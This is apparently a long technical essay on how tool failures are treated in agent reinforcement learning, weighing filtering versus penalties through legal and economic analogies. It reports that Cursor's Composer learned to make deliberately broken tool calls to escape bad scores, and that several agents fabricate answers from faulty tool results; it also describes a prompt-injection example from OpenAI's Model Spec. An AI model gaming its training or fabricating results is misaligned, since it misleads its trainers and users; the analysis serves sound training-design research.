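An agent can also stop using its tools because it loses the ability to write a valid call. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on tasks that required several tool calls. Its average score fell from 3.5 percent to zero. Tool calls have to appear between special markers, and training had made some of these markers far too likely, so the model began to insert them into ordinary sentences. Eventually, it often wrote only the marker that opens a tool call, immediately followed by the one that ends its turn.

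The model still had much of its earlier ability. On a different benchmark, it scored zero with the call format from training, while the untrained model scored 31.6 percent. When Hao and colleagues switched to another format, it scored 24.8 percent, almost the same as the untrained model's 26.0. Both models failed all the multi-turn tasks in that format, so the result is weak evidence about long episodes. An agent that had learned to avoid tools would presumably avoid them in either format.

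Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions raised the score on the original tasks to 20.0 percent, and adding written reflections on the model's attempts raised it to 25.8 percent. Excusing tool failures would probably not have helped much, because the problem was how the model wrote its calls. When measured tool use falls to zero, it therefore helps to read the raw text before concluding that the agent has stopped trying to call its tools.

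### How often finished models skip their tools

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured the resulting behavior in 19 models from several companies. It has 750 tasks that require a tool, in fields such as medicine and finance, and 250 that don't. In the tasks that require one, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, so the final answer shows whether the model used that value.

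The models failed to make a valid call in 12 to 29 percent of the tasks that required one. Seventeen of the models ignored the result after a call in only 0.7 to 5.5 percent of tasks, but two Llama 3.1 models did so in 11 and 30 percent. Those two also called tools in 78 and 98 percent of the tasks that didn't need any, which the other models almost never did.

For most of these models, failing to call a tool was a bigger problem than disregarding its answer. The benchmark can't show whether training with unreliable tools was the cause, because Soni tested finished models whose training histories differ in many ways. Soni also counted any task without a valid, executed call as skipped, which would include malformed attempts. A model might also have skipped a call because it was confident in a remembered value.

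### People who ignore alarms

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who work with automated systems. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called relying on automation too much "misuse" and using it too little "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, to miss as few emergencies as possible. Most alarms then turn out to be false, and operators respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry wolf effect.

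The evidence on how closely people track reliability is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored both the more and the less reliable warnings about road hazards, and cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may continue to depend on automation that is less than about 75 percent reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

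Bad experiences can discourage an agent from using a helpful tool, just as they can lead an operator to ignore a helpful alarm. But the operator still hears the alarm and may notice when it turns out to be right. An agent that never calls its tool gets no results from it, so further training gives it no way to discover that the tool now works.

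## What goes wrong if tool failures are left out of training?

Penalizing an agent for every failure can teach it to avoid a useful tool, so many developers leave failures they attribute to the tool out of training. This is reasonable when the agent could neither cause nor avoid the failure. But if the agent has some control over the failure, leaving it out gives the agent a way to escape a bad score.

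### Retrying, resuming and removing

The simplest response to a crash is to repeat the step that failed. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, has time limits and retries at several layers, from creating the sandbox to computing the reward. But repeating a step isn't always safe. For example, a command that adds an order to a database may add it again when repeated. The training system in *Rufus-Air* (2026) therefore retries a command only if the failure proves that the command never started. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and has to decide what to do.

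*Belayer* (2026) handles crashes in the middle of an episode by saving the text so far together with the matching files and running programs. The episode can then continue from its last saved action. Restoring only the text would leave the agent relying on files that no longer exist.

Other systems remove the episode. *MintAct* (2026) and *ClawGym II* (2026) exclude episodes with environment failures from both the group's average and the update. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a crashed container can lower the reward through no fault of the agent and so add noise to the advantages. Solar Open 2's developers log a reason for every failed episode and remove those that failed because of the environment. If more than half the group remains, they duplicate remaining episodes to restore its size; otherwise, they discard the whole group.

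That last step can change which tasks the agent practices. With eight attempts per group, a task whose attempts crash 10 percent of the time would lose about 0.5 percent of its groups, while one with a 40 percent crash rate would lose 41 percent.

Nobody seems to have measured the benefit of removing tool failures from training by itself. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate simulated everyday apps by writing Python. Their early runs stalled at solving about 47 percent of test tasks, and similar runs reached 73 to 74 percent after they stabilized the environment. But they had also isolated episodes from one another and replaced unhealthy servers, and they couldn't separate these effects.

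### Filtering out the agent's own failures

Some filters drop episodes because of how the agent behaved. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, was trained with "compact filtering", which ignores any episode that fills the context window, reaches the maximum number of steps or runs out of time. The filter was meant to discourage excessive thinking at each step and to avoid rewarding accidental successes. For example, an agent may write a correct patch early, then edit random files until it hits a limit. The tests still pass, so a reward would reinforce the aimless editing.

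In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, Together AI found that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. In another run with the filter, responses got shorter while the number of steps rose, although that run alone can't show that the filter caused this. The time limit covers slow writing by the agent as well as slow execution by the environment, so with the filter the agent isn't penalized for either.

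In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python, but the training kept producing sudden, enormous updates. They traced this to tool output that looks unlike the model's original training data. After such output, the model writes more erratic text, which then becomes part of its context, and after several turns it may write nonsense made of very improbable tokens. They filtered out episodes with "void turns", in which the agent writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer.

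Penalizing such an episode can destabilize training. The ratio ρ in the GRPO formula has the token's old probability in its denominator, so it can become huge when that probability is tiny. If the advantage is negative, the formula's clipping doesn't cap a large ratio. Xue and colleagues treat void turns as a symptom of this breakdown and leave the whole episode out of the update. Their comparison used the best score within 1,000 updates:

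| Training method, 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Stop at a void turn, but keep the episode in training | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Filter by extreme ratios | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Filter episodes with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Stopping the nonsensical output early helped only a little, so most of the gain came from leaving these episodes out of the update. Void turns are the agent's own failures, however, and the argument for not penalizing them is that the penalty does more harm than good.

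An agent rewarded only for its final answer has little reason to avoid failed tool calls if it gets the answer right eventually. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that under ordinary GRPO, the share of failed calls in successful episodes leveled off at about 10 percent in a 14-billion-parameter model and 15 percent in a 32-billion-parameter one.

The method generates 32 attempts at each problem and trains on 16. It keeps a random half of the failures and half of the successes, favoring those successes with few tool errors and clean formatting. Tool errors kept falling, and the agent's answers were shorter and more accurate than with ordinary GRPO, although the method also generated twice as many attempts.

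Because the method keeps equal shares of successes and failures, an agent can't hide a failure by breaking a tool call. The method could still cause trouble if the tools were unreliable, because a run in which the agent recovered from an outage and answered correctly would be less likely to enter the training data than one with no outage.

### How excusing timeouts can reward a bad choice

Suppose the revenue agent can find the total in two ways. A direct method reads a summary table and is right half the time. A heavy query searches every order and is right 40 percent of the time, wrong 10 percent and times out 50 percent. The direct method is better because it is right more often. This example assumes the agent chooses each method equally often and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

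If timeouts count as failures, the average reward is 0.45. The heavy query's expected advantage is 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 and the direct method's is +0.05, so training favors the direct method.

If training drops the timeouts before taking the average, the remaining heavy queries are right 80 percent of the time, and the average reward of all remaining attempts is 0.60. A heavy query that finishes then has an expected advantage of 0.80 − 0.60 = +0.20. Only half of them finish, so the average is +0.10 for each heavy query the agent starts. The direct method gets 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10, so the agent learns to choose heavy queries even though half of them time out.

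A trainer can also keep the excused episodes in the average and then exclude them from the update, as Wu and colleagues did with episodes that were too long. That weakens the bias here but doesn't remove it:

| Treatment of timeouts | Heavy query | Direct method | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | −0.05 | +0.05 | Direct method |
| Drop before averaging | +0.10 | −0.10 | Heavy query |
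| Keep in the average, exclude from the update | +0.175 | +0.05 | Heavy query |

Dropping a timeout gives it an advantage of zero, which has the same effect as giving it the average reward of 0.60. The heavy query is then worth 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the direct method.

The training curve would not show the problem. As the agent moves toward always using the heavy query, its success rate on the episodes kept for training rises from 60 to 80 percent, while its success rate on all episodes falls from 45 to 40 percent.

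Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, ran into a version of this problem with its Composer model. Training originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the average reward is 0.30, but after a bad start the agent has only a 5 percent chance of success. Continuing has an expected reward of 0.05, while a discarded episode has the same effect on training as one that earned the average of 0.30. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

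Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they dropped attempts that exceeded the length limit. The share of overlong attempts rose. They suggest that many of these attempts were repetitive, and that without a penalty the model had no signal to stop repeating itself. After they restored the penalty, the share fell quickly whenever it spiked.

### When it is safe to excuse a fault

A trainer can safely excuse a fault if the agent's actions couldn't have affected whether it happened. Suppose a power cut destroys a random fifth of all attempts. Dropping them removes a fifth of the heavy queries and a fifth of the direct attempts, so the comparison between them stays the same on average. Counting them as failures wouldn't bias the choice either, because the power cut affects both kinds of attempt at the same rate on average. Excusing them only makes the signal less noisy.

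If the agent can influence whether a tool fails, the trainer has to guess what reward the failed attempts would have earned. Leaving them out is equivalent to assuming they would have earned the average reward. An action that crashed the server every time would then be treated as average, even if it was useless.

Discarding runs that hit a tool failure can bias training even when the agent didn't cause the failure. Suppose a training server has a 1 percent chance of crashing each minute, whatever the agent does. One method would succeed 40 percent of the time without crashes, but its successes take 10 minutes and its failures take an hour. About 90 percent of the successes finish without a crash, compared with 55 percent of the failures, so the method succeeds in 52 percent of the runs that are kept. That makes it look better than a 10-minute method that succeeds half the time. Restarting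 from scratch after each crash would leave the same bias, but resuming from a saved point would avoid it.

Pu and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of crash. If the agent's code loops until it times out, or uses up its own memory, the episode gets a reward of 0. If another episode on the same machine uses up the memory, they remove the affected episode before calculating the average. They acknowledge that this attribution is a heuristic, and that misattributing a crash the agent caused to the server would bias training in the agent's favor. They didn't record how many episodes they excluded.

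They went further with a second agent, which repaired software, and gave crashes, timeouts and missing patches a reward of −0.2, compared with 0 for a wrong patch. A similar penalty in the revenue example would lower the heavy query's value from 0.40 to 0.30. The penalty removes any incentive to time out, but the agent also loses more reward if the trainer wrongly blames it for a server error.

Epoch AI describes a coding benchmark, also called DeepSWE, that makes a similar distinction, counting agent timeouts as failures but excluding infrastructure errors from the score.

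### Faults that users will also meet

Some faults occur only in training. For example, Together AI ran so many containers at once that it crashed the software managing them. Faults such as rate limits and database timeouts are also part of normal use.

This difference can change which method is better in the timeout example. If users will get the same timeouts, the heavy query works 40 percent of the time and the direct method is better. If the timeouts happen only because the training database is slow, and the lost queries would have succeeded as often as the others, the heavy query would work 80 percent of the time for users, and dropping the timeouts would lead to the right choice. The trainer usually can't be sure that the lost queries would have done as well, since they may be the ones that would never have finished, but repairing the database removes the need to guess.

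| Fault | Could the agent have influenced it? | Will users meet it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another episode uses up a training machine's memory | No | No | Resume or remove the episode |
| The agent's code loops until it times out | Yes | Yes | Count it as a failure |
| A web service goes down for everyone | No | Yes | Keep the episode and judge the agent's response |
| A heavy query times out because the training database is slow | Yes | No | Repair the database |

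The agent is not to blame for the web service's outage, but it still chooses what to do next. It might try another source, admit that it has no answer, or invent one. Deleting the episode removes the penalty for inventing an answer along with the penalty for the outage. If the tool fails silently, deleting the episode also removes a reason for the agent to check the tool's results.

Time limits in training can create similar problems. Together AI gave each patch's tests five minutes during training, while the official evaluation allows 30. A correct patch whose tests take ten minutes would fail in training but pass in the evaluation.

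### Is a biased signal better than a collapse?

Trainers who filter more broadly can reply that an unfiltered run may not produce a working agent. Xue and colleagues' results support this, since their best unfiltered score on AIME 2024 was less than half the filtered one. *CLEANER* (2026) makes the related argument that failed code runs stay in the agent's history and add noise to everything it writes afterwards, and proposes training on cleaned-up episodes instead.

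Faults in the environment can be just as disruptive. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, a single sandbox error could leave the agent with empty tool outputs for about 40 steps. Penalizing everything the agent did in those steps would teach it little. The developers repaired the sandbox, which prevents such errors without giving the agent a new way to escape a penalty.

The evidence for filtering the agent's own failures is stronger for void turns than for timeouts. Xue and colleagues showed a large gain from filtering void turns and proposed an explanation for the gain. A timeout can have many causes, and an agent can often cause one by choosing a slower method.

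A trainer who filters out tool failures can watch for the bias by recording how many episodes each rule removes. In the revenue example, the share of episodes removed would rise from 25 to 50 percent as the agent learned to prefer the heavy query. A separate test that counts every timeout as a failure would show the agent's true success rate falling.

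## When does an agent have reason to check its tools?

Excusing an agent for silent faults removes its reason to check what its tools return. How much harm that does depends on whether the checks were worth making. Counting the rows behind a database query is quick and might keep an error out of the revenue report, but an agent that verified every result three times would finish little work.

### The value of a check

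Let p be the probability that a tool's result is faulty, judged from the agent's visible history. Let q be the chance that a check would avert the resulting loss, L the size of that loss, and c the cost of checking. An agent that trusts the result expects to lose pL, while one that checks expects to lose p(1 − q)L + c. Checking is better when

p × q × L > c.

Suppose the query tool drops rows in 5 percent of calls, and a row count leads the agent to the right total in 80 percent of those cases. A wrong total loses the whole reward of 1, and running the count deducts 0.02. Before that deduction, the count adds 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if the tool dropped rows in fewer than 2.5 percent of calls. A second check with the same deduction and success rate isn't worthwhile, because only a 1 percent chance of a wrong total remains,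 and the check would add only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008.

Checks can also lead the agent to reject a correct result. If that mistake is as harmful as a wrong total, a false alarm rate of about 2 percent cancels the net gain from checking in this example.

An agent can do better by checking only when something looks odd. Suppose every truncated result has exactly 400 rows, and so do 1 percent of complete results. Seeing 400 rows then raises the probability of a fault from 5 to 84 percent, and seeing any other number lowers it to zero. An agent that runs the count only when it sees 400 rows averts as many losses as one that always runs it, but it runs the count in only 6 percent of episodes. This nearly doubles its net gain, from 0.020 to 0.039.

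The reward also has to reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose a tool that looks up drug doses is wrong once in a thousand calls, and a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a wrong revenue total. A check with the same 80 percent success rate is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.08, four times the reward the agent gives up to run it. But if every wrong answer scores 0, the agent loses only 1 by being wrong, so the check is worth only 0.0008 to it. Economists who study law call this the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

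### Checks that reveal nothing

Some faults can't be detected by the agent. For example, if a branch office never entered half its orders, the database still returns every row it has, and the row count matches. Here q is zero, so no check is worth running. Penalizing the agent for the wrong total might teach it to prefer another source, if it has one. If it doesn't, the penalty only adds noise to training.

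Repeating the query is a weak check if 70 percent of truncations recur on the second try, because the repeat can expose only the other 30 percent. It is then worth at most 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is less than the 0.02 penalty for making it. When the two results agree, the probability of a fault falls only from 5 percent to 3.6 percent. An agent that treated the results as independent would be much too confident that there was no fault.

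Whether a check is independent depends on the fault. A row count goes through the same query tool, but its result is a single row, so a 400-row limit can't truncate it. But if the tool reads an out-of-date copy of the database, the count will match the query's results even though both are out of date. The agent would then have to look outside the database, perhaps at invoices, which probably takes more work.

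### How the trainer's rule changes the incentive

In the example, whether the agent has reason to check depends on the training rule. The penalties below include the 0.02 for checking and assume that the trainer considers skipping the row count unreasonable.

| Trainer's rule | Cost to the agent of trusting the result | Cost to the agent of checking it | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize every failure | 0.05 | 0.03 | Checking |
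| Excuse every tool failure | 0 | 0.02 | Trusting |
| Penalize failures after an unreasonable omission | 0.05 | 0.02 | Checking |
| Penalize only the failures that the omitted check would have prevented | 0.04 | 0.02 | Checking |

Penalizing every failure makes the agent's gain from checking equal to the true gain, 0.02, and the trainer doesn't have to estimate p or q. Excusing every tool failure gives the agent no benefit from checking, so the check only lowers its reward.

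The rules based on unreasonable omissions also preserve the incentive to check, but only if the trainer sets the standard correctly. If she thinks row counts are unnecessary, she will excuse every truncation, and the agent will have no reason to count rows. If she demands a check that has a burden of 0.045 and averts 0.04 of expected loss, an agent that is liable for every failure after skipping it will comply, because skipping carries an expected penalty of 0.05. Limiting the penalty to failures the check would have prevented corrects this, because the agent would then skip the check and accept an expected penalty of 0.04. But the trainer rarely knows which individual failures those are. ECHO, a method for training agents, is a fault-based rule of this general kind.

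These comparisons also depend on the reward including a penalty for checking. Without one, the agent will run any check, such as a row count, that has the slightest chance of helping. But the penalty can backfire because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four of the eight attempts in a group check and four don't. In about 78 percent of such groups, no attempt reports a wrong total. The rewards are then 0.98 for the attempts that checked and 1 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If one unchecked attempt fails and the rest succeed, the attempts that checked get only about +0.35, because the failure makes the standard deviation much larger. Averaged over all groups with this four-four split, checking gets an advantage of roughly −0.7, so training discourages it even though its expected benefit is twice the penalty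 for checking. Subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation would give checking a small advantage with the right sign, +0.01 on average.

### The barge and the missing attendant

Courts have long had to decide whether someone should have guarded against another party's mistake. *Legal Theory*, an introduction to the economics of law, describes the two main standards. A negligence rule makes people pay for harm caused by their unreasonable conduct, while strict liability makes them pay even if they acted reasonably. Many economists think such rules should minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The checking rule has the same aim, with wrong answers in place of accidents.

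The best-known formula for reasonable conduct comes from an American appeals court case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). While a tug's crew were adjusting mooring lines in New York Harbor, a barge broke loose, ran into a tanker and began to leak. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the day before, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

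B < P × L.

The court held that the barge's owner had to bear part of the loss from the sinking. The agent, which didn't drop the rows, is in a similar position to the barge's attendant, who didn't cast the barge adrift but could have stopped someone else's error from becoming a larger loss.

Hand's formula has no term for the chance that the precaution works. In the revenue example, P × L is 0.05, but the row count averts only 0.04 of that expected harm. Read literally, the formula would require a check with a burden of 0.045, even though the burden exceeds the harm averted. Economists usually fix this by comparing the burden of a little more care with the resulting reduction in expected harm. That version is the same as the checking rule.

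A harder objection is that courts can't know the quantities. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of a 1980 article by Rizzo, reports his argument that efficiency is an impossible goal for tort law, the law of compensation for harm. He concluded that strict liability is preferable to negligence. Unlike judges, trainers can run a tool thousands of times and count its faults. But the fault rate can change whenever an engineer updates the tool, and q changes as the agent gets better at recovering from errors. A standard that was right at the start of training may be wrong by the end. Penalizing every failure avoids this problem because it needs no standard.

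### How carefully, and how often

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared the two rules by the incentives they give people to reduce accidents. In the standard model, a person spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and it does harm h. The socially best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the person pays both terms and so chooses that level. A negligence standard set at that level leads to the same choice, because someone who meets it pays nothing for accidents, while someone who takes less care has to pay for them.

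The rules differ in how much risky activity they encourage. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* explains the standard view with the example of a driver. Courts ask whether he was speeding, but not whether his trips were worth the risk. A careful driver therefore has no legal reason to skip a trip that endangers other people more than it benefits him. *Sharing Residual Liability* notes that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000, a difference the courts ignore.

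For an agent, care corresponds to checking a result, and activity corresponds to calling the tool at all. Suppose the revenue agent could instead take the total from an audited annual report, which is always right but carries a loss of 0.025 for finding and reading it. Using the database with a row count carries a total loss of 0.03, made up of 0.02 for the check and 0.01 for the failures it misses, so the report is better. An agent penalized for every failure would learn to use the report. If the trainer excuses any failure that follows a reasonable check, the agent bears only the 0.02 loss for the check, so it chooses the database. The heavy query likewise looked attractive once the trainer stopped counting its timeouts.

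Trainers can fix this more easily than courts can, because they have a log of every call. Adding a penalty of 0.01 to each database call would bring the agent's total penalty per call back to 0.03. In general, whether a choice counts as care or activity depends on whether the court or trainer inspects it. If the trainer's standard covers the choice of tool as well as the check, choosing the tool becomes part of taking care.

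Shavell's comparison also assumes, for simplicity, that the parties don't mind risk and that running the legal system costs nothing. The first assumption fits standard training fairly well, since training is designed to raise the average reward. The second fits less well, because a fault-based rule requires someone, or another model, to judge what the agent should have done in each failed episode, whereas penalizing every failure requires only the final score.

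According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and he thinks the second requirement is a mistake. Calling a tool is about the most common thing an agent does, so following the courts would favor a fault-based rule. The checking rule doesn't support that conclusion, because p, q, L and c don't depend on how many other agents make the same call.

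### Employers and their employees

Many legal systems make employers pay for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, looks like a precedent for penalizing an agent when its tool fails.

One common economic argument for the rule is that employers hire, train, supervise and dismiss their employees, so liability gives them a reason to do these things well. Another is that employees often can't afford to pay for serious harm, which weakens their incentive to be careful.

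The comparison with an employer only partly holds. The revenue agent can choose a tool and inspect its results, much as an employer hires and supervises workers. An employer can also train workers or dock their pay to make them more careful, but the agent can't do anything to make the database more reliable. If the agent has only one tool and no way to check it, employer's liability isn't a useful model, because the agent has no decision to improve.

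An outside web service may be more like an independent contractor. People who hire contractors generally aren't liable for the contractors' negligence, but they can be liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent one. Under a similar rule, training would excuse the agent when a service with a good record fails, but penalize it for relying on a service that had already given contradictory answers. The agent would still need a reason to look for such contradictions.

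### Using the evidence about bad luck

Economists who study employment contracts ask what evidence a worker's pay should depend on. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (Holmström, 1979) analyzes an employer who sees the result of a worker's effort but not the effort itself. Luck also affects the result. The worker dislikes risk and the employer doesn't mind it, so the employer has to pay the worker extra to accept an income that depends on luck.

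Let f(x | a) be the probability of outcome x when the worker's effort is a, and let fₐ be the rate at which that probability changes with effort. If u is the value the worker places on his pay s, the best contract satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x | a) / f(x | a),

where λ and μ are positive constants. The last fraction measures how strongly the outcome suggests that the worker tried hard. Pay should be high after outcomes that effort makes more likely, even though in equilibrium the employer already knows how hard the worker will try.

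Suppose the employer also sees a signal y, such as a record of the weather. Holmström showed that the employer can write a better contract by using y whenever y adds information about effort beyond what x provides, a result called the informativeness principle. This holds even if the worker can't influence y. Farm workers don't control rainfall, but a poor harvest is stronger evidence of idleness in a year of good rain than in a drought.

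A log of tool faults can work the same way. Suppose a careful agent makes arithmetic errors in 2 percent of its reports and a careless one in 10 percent, and an outage ruins 5 percent of all attempts. The careless agent is then about twice as likely to fail. If the log shows no outage, it is five times as likely to fail. If the log shows an outage, both agents were certain to fail, so the failure is no reason to penalize either.

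A log showing that a tool failed counts in the agent's favor if the agent could have done nothing about it, but against the agent if a good check was available. For example, when a tool truncates its output in a way that a row count would usually reveal, an agent that counts the rows still gets the total wrong 20 percent of the time, and an agent that skips the count always gets it wrong. A wrong total is therefore five times as likely if the agent skipped the check as if it made it.

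The employer in Holmström's problem can't see effort, but a trainer can read every query the agent wrote, so she doesn't have to infer from a wrong total that it never counted the rows. She could reward the count directly. However, she may not know whether the count was worth making, which depends on the fault rate and on how well counting rows detects faults.

The other difference is that the worker dislikes risk. A worker who didn't mind risk, and could afford the losses, would accept a contract that gave him everything the business earned in return for a fixed fee. He would then have the right incentives without any record of the weather. For an agent trained to maximize expected reward, a certain reward of 0.5 is likewise worth as much as an even chance of 0 or 1, so the trainer doesn't have to compensate the agent for bad luck.

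The revenue agent gains 0.02 on average by checking, but individual rewards vary by much more than that, which makes the gain hard to detect in training. A trainer comparing attempts with and without a check would need about 570 of each before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If she knew that faults occur in 5 percent of attempts and which attempts had one, she would need about 80 of each, because the attempts without faults all succeed and add no noise.

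The case for not penalizing agents for bad luck is weaker in training than in employment. A worker bears the risk of bad luck however long he stays in the job, while a trainer can average it out by running more attempts. If attempts take little computing, she can simply penalize every failure, but if each takes an hour, a fault log may be very useful to her.

### Judging managers on what they control

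Under the controllability principle in accounting, companies should judge managers only on what those managers can control. A shop manager, for example, might answer for her staffing costs but not for the rent that headquarters negotiated. Applied to agents, the principle seems to imply that trainers should excuse every tool fault.

How much control an agent has depends on the event being judged. The revenue agent has no control over whether the database drops rows, but it has some control over whether a wrong total ends up in the report. It would be unfair to judge the agent on the dropped rows, but not on the report, at least if a check was available. The principle alone doesn't tell the trainer which event to judge.

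The controllability principle also conflicts with the informativeness principle. Antle and Demski (1988) examined this conflict in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* and argued that a measure should be judged by whether it adds to what the other information shows about the manager's actions. A company might reasonably compare a shop's sales with those of nearby shops, even though the manager doesn't control the other shops' sales, because the comparison removes the effect of a regional recession. GRPO's group average is useful for a similar reason, since it reflects the difficulty of the task, which the agent doesn't control.

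### What developers say agents should trust

A fault-based rule needs a standard of reasonable trust, and two leading developers have published partial ones. Anthropic's is in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. The January 2026 version tells Claude to use judgment about material such as tool results and documents. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should be more skeptical of unreliable websites. The document also says that Anthropic may give Claude further guidelines on particular matters, including tool integrations.

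This is a presumption of trust for tools with a good reputation. The checking rule gives the same result if such tools fail rarely enough, which means in fewer than 2.5 percent of calls in the revenue example. It gives a different one for a familiar tool that silently drops rows in 5 percent of calls. Agents often skip worthwhile checks, and here a trainer who applied the presumption literally would excuse the wrong total because the agent saw no clear evidence of a fault, even though a row count was worth twice its cost.

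The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, focuses more on manipulation. Tool outputs have no authority by default, so if a web page contains a command, the model should treat it as information rather than obey it. The model should consider which call produced the output, how trustworthy the source is, and how much the user probably knows about it. An instruction file in the current project deserves more trust than a text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

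One of the document's examples is close to a check on a faulty tool. A user asks the model to follow security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include an instruction for staff to disable two-factor authentication. The model should notice that this contradicts normal practice and ask the user to confirm before doing anything. The checking rule also supports asking, because the instruction is odd, the potential loss is large, and asking takes little effort. OpenAI similarly recommends backups and trial runs before actions that the model can't undo, which are the cases where L is largest.

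The rules about authority don't settle whether to believe the numbers from a database that drops half its rows, though, because its output contains no instructions. A general passage on mistakes in carrying out a task is more relevant. Under it, the model should try to avoid factual errors, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. An agent that reported $1.1 million and added that it hadn't confirmed the number of rows would come closer to this standard than one that gave only the total.

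OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganized around five values, including acting with care. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news article, reports a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the two versions and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged, so models should presumably still distrust commands in tool outputs by default.

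The revision also changed OpenAI's list of risks. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the new list separates manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A tool that breaks by accident doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. If the model reports the broken tool's figure without checking it, someone still has to decide whether the failure originated with the model.

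Neither company's standard specifies how often tools fail or how much effort checking takes, and a general document could hardly do that for every tool. The 2025 *Model Spec* recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool to judge whether it is trustworthy. This would also help a trainer, who could fairly expect the agent to count the rows if the query tool's description included a warning that large results sometimes arrive incomplete.

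## Do current agents believe faulty tools?

Agents can fail to check a tool's result even when the check is worth making. In tests with deliberately broken tools, current agents usually notice a fault that comes with an error message, but they often accept wrong or incomplete results that come without one. Some agents notice that a result looks wrong but still pass it on to the user.

### Real files, real databases and nine kinds of fault

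The closest test to the revenue example is *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a Carnegie Mellon University study. Its agents worked with real files and databases, a local web server and a command line, so a "permission denied" message came from the operating system. The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and a way around the fault, and injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on about half of retries, while the other six were permanent.

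Four agents made 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate language model compared each final answer with the known answer and classified it as correct, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. Runs with no answer also counted as honest failures.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
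| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4, although the two would score nearly the same on a benchmark that counted only correct answers.

The type of fault also made a large difference. When a tool returned partial data, 38.3 percent of runs ended in fabrication. In one example, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. When the operating system denied permission, 15.3 percent of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1 percent in honest failure.

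The fabrication rate reported for partial data is probably too low. In about 100 of the 324 runs, the agent never received degraded data, either because it didn't make the targeted call or because the fault couldn't shorten the result, as with a single row. The rate in the remaining runs could be as high as 56 percent.

### Accepting bad data at first contact

The paper calls the mechanism "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the degraded result the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. This is evidence against a plausible alternative, that agents invent answers after many failed retries.

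That comparison is weaker than it seems. Truncated results never look like failures, so runs with truncated results all fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When access was denied, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 percent no matter how often the agent retried.

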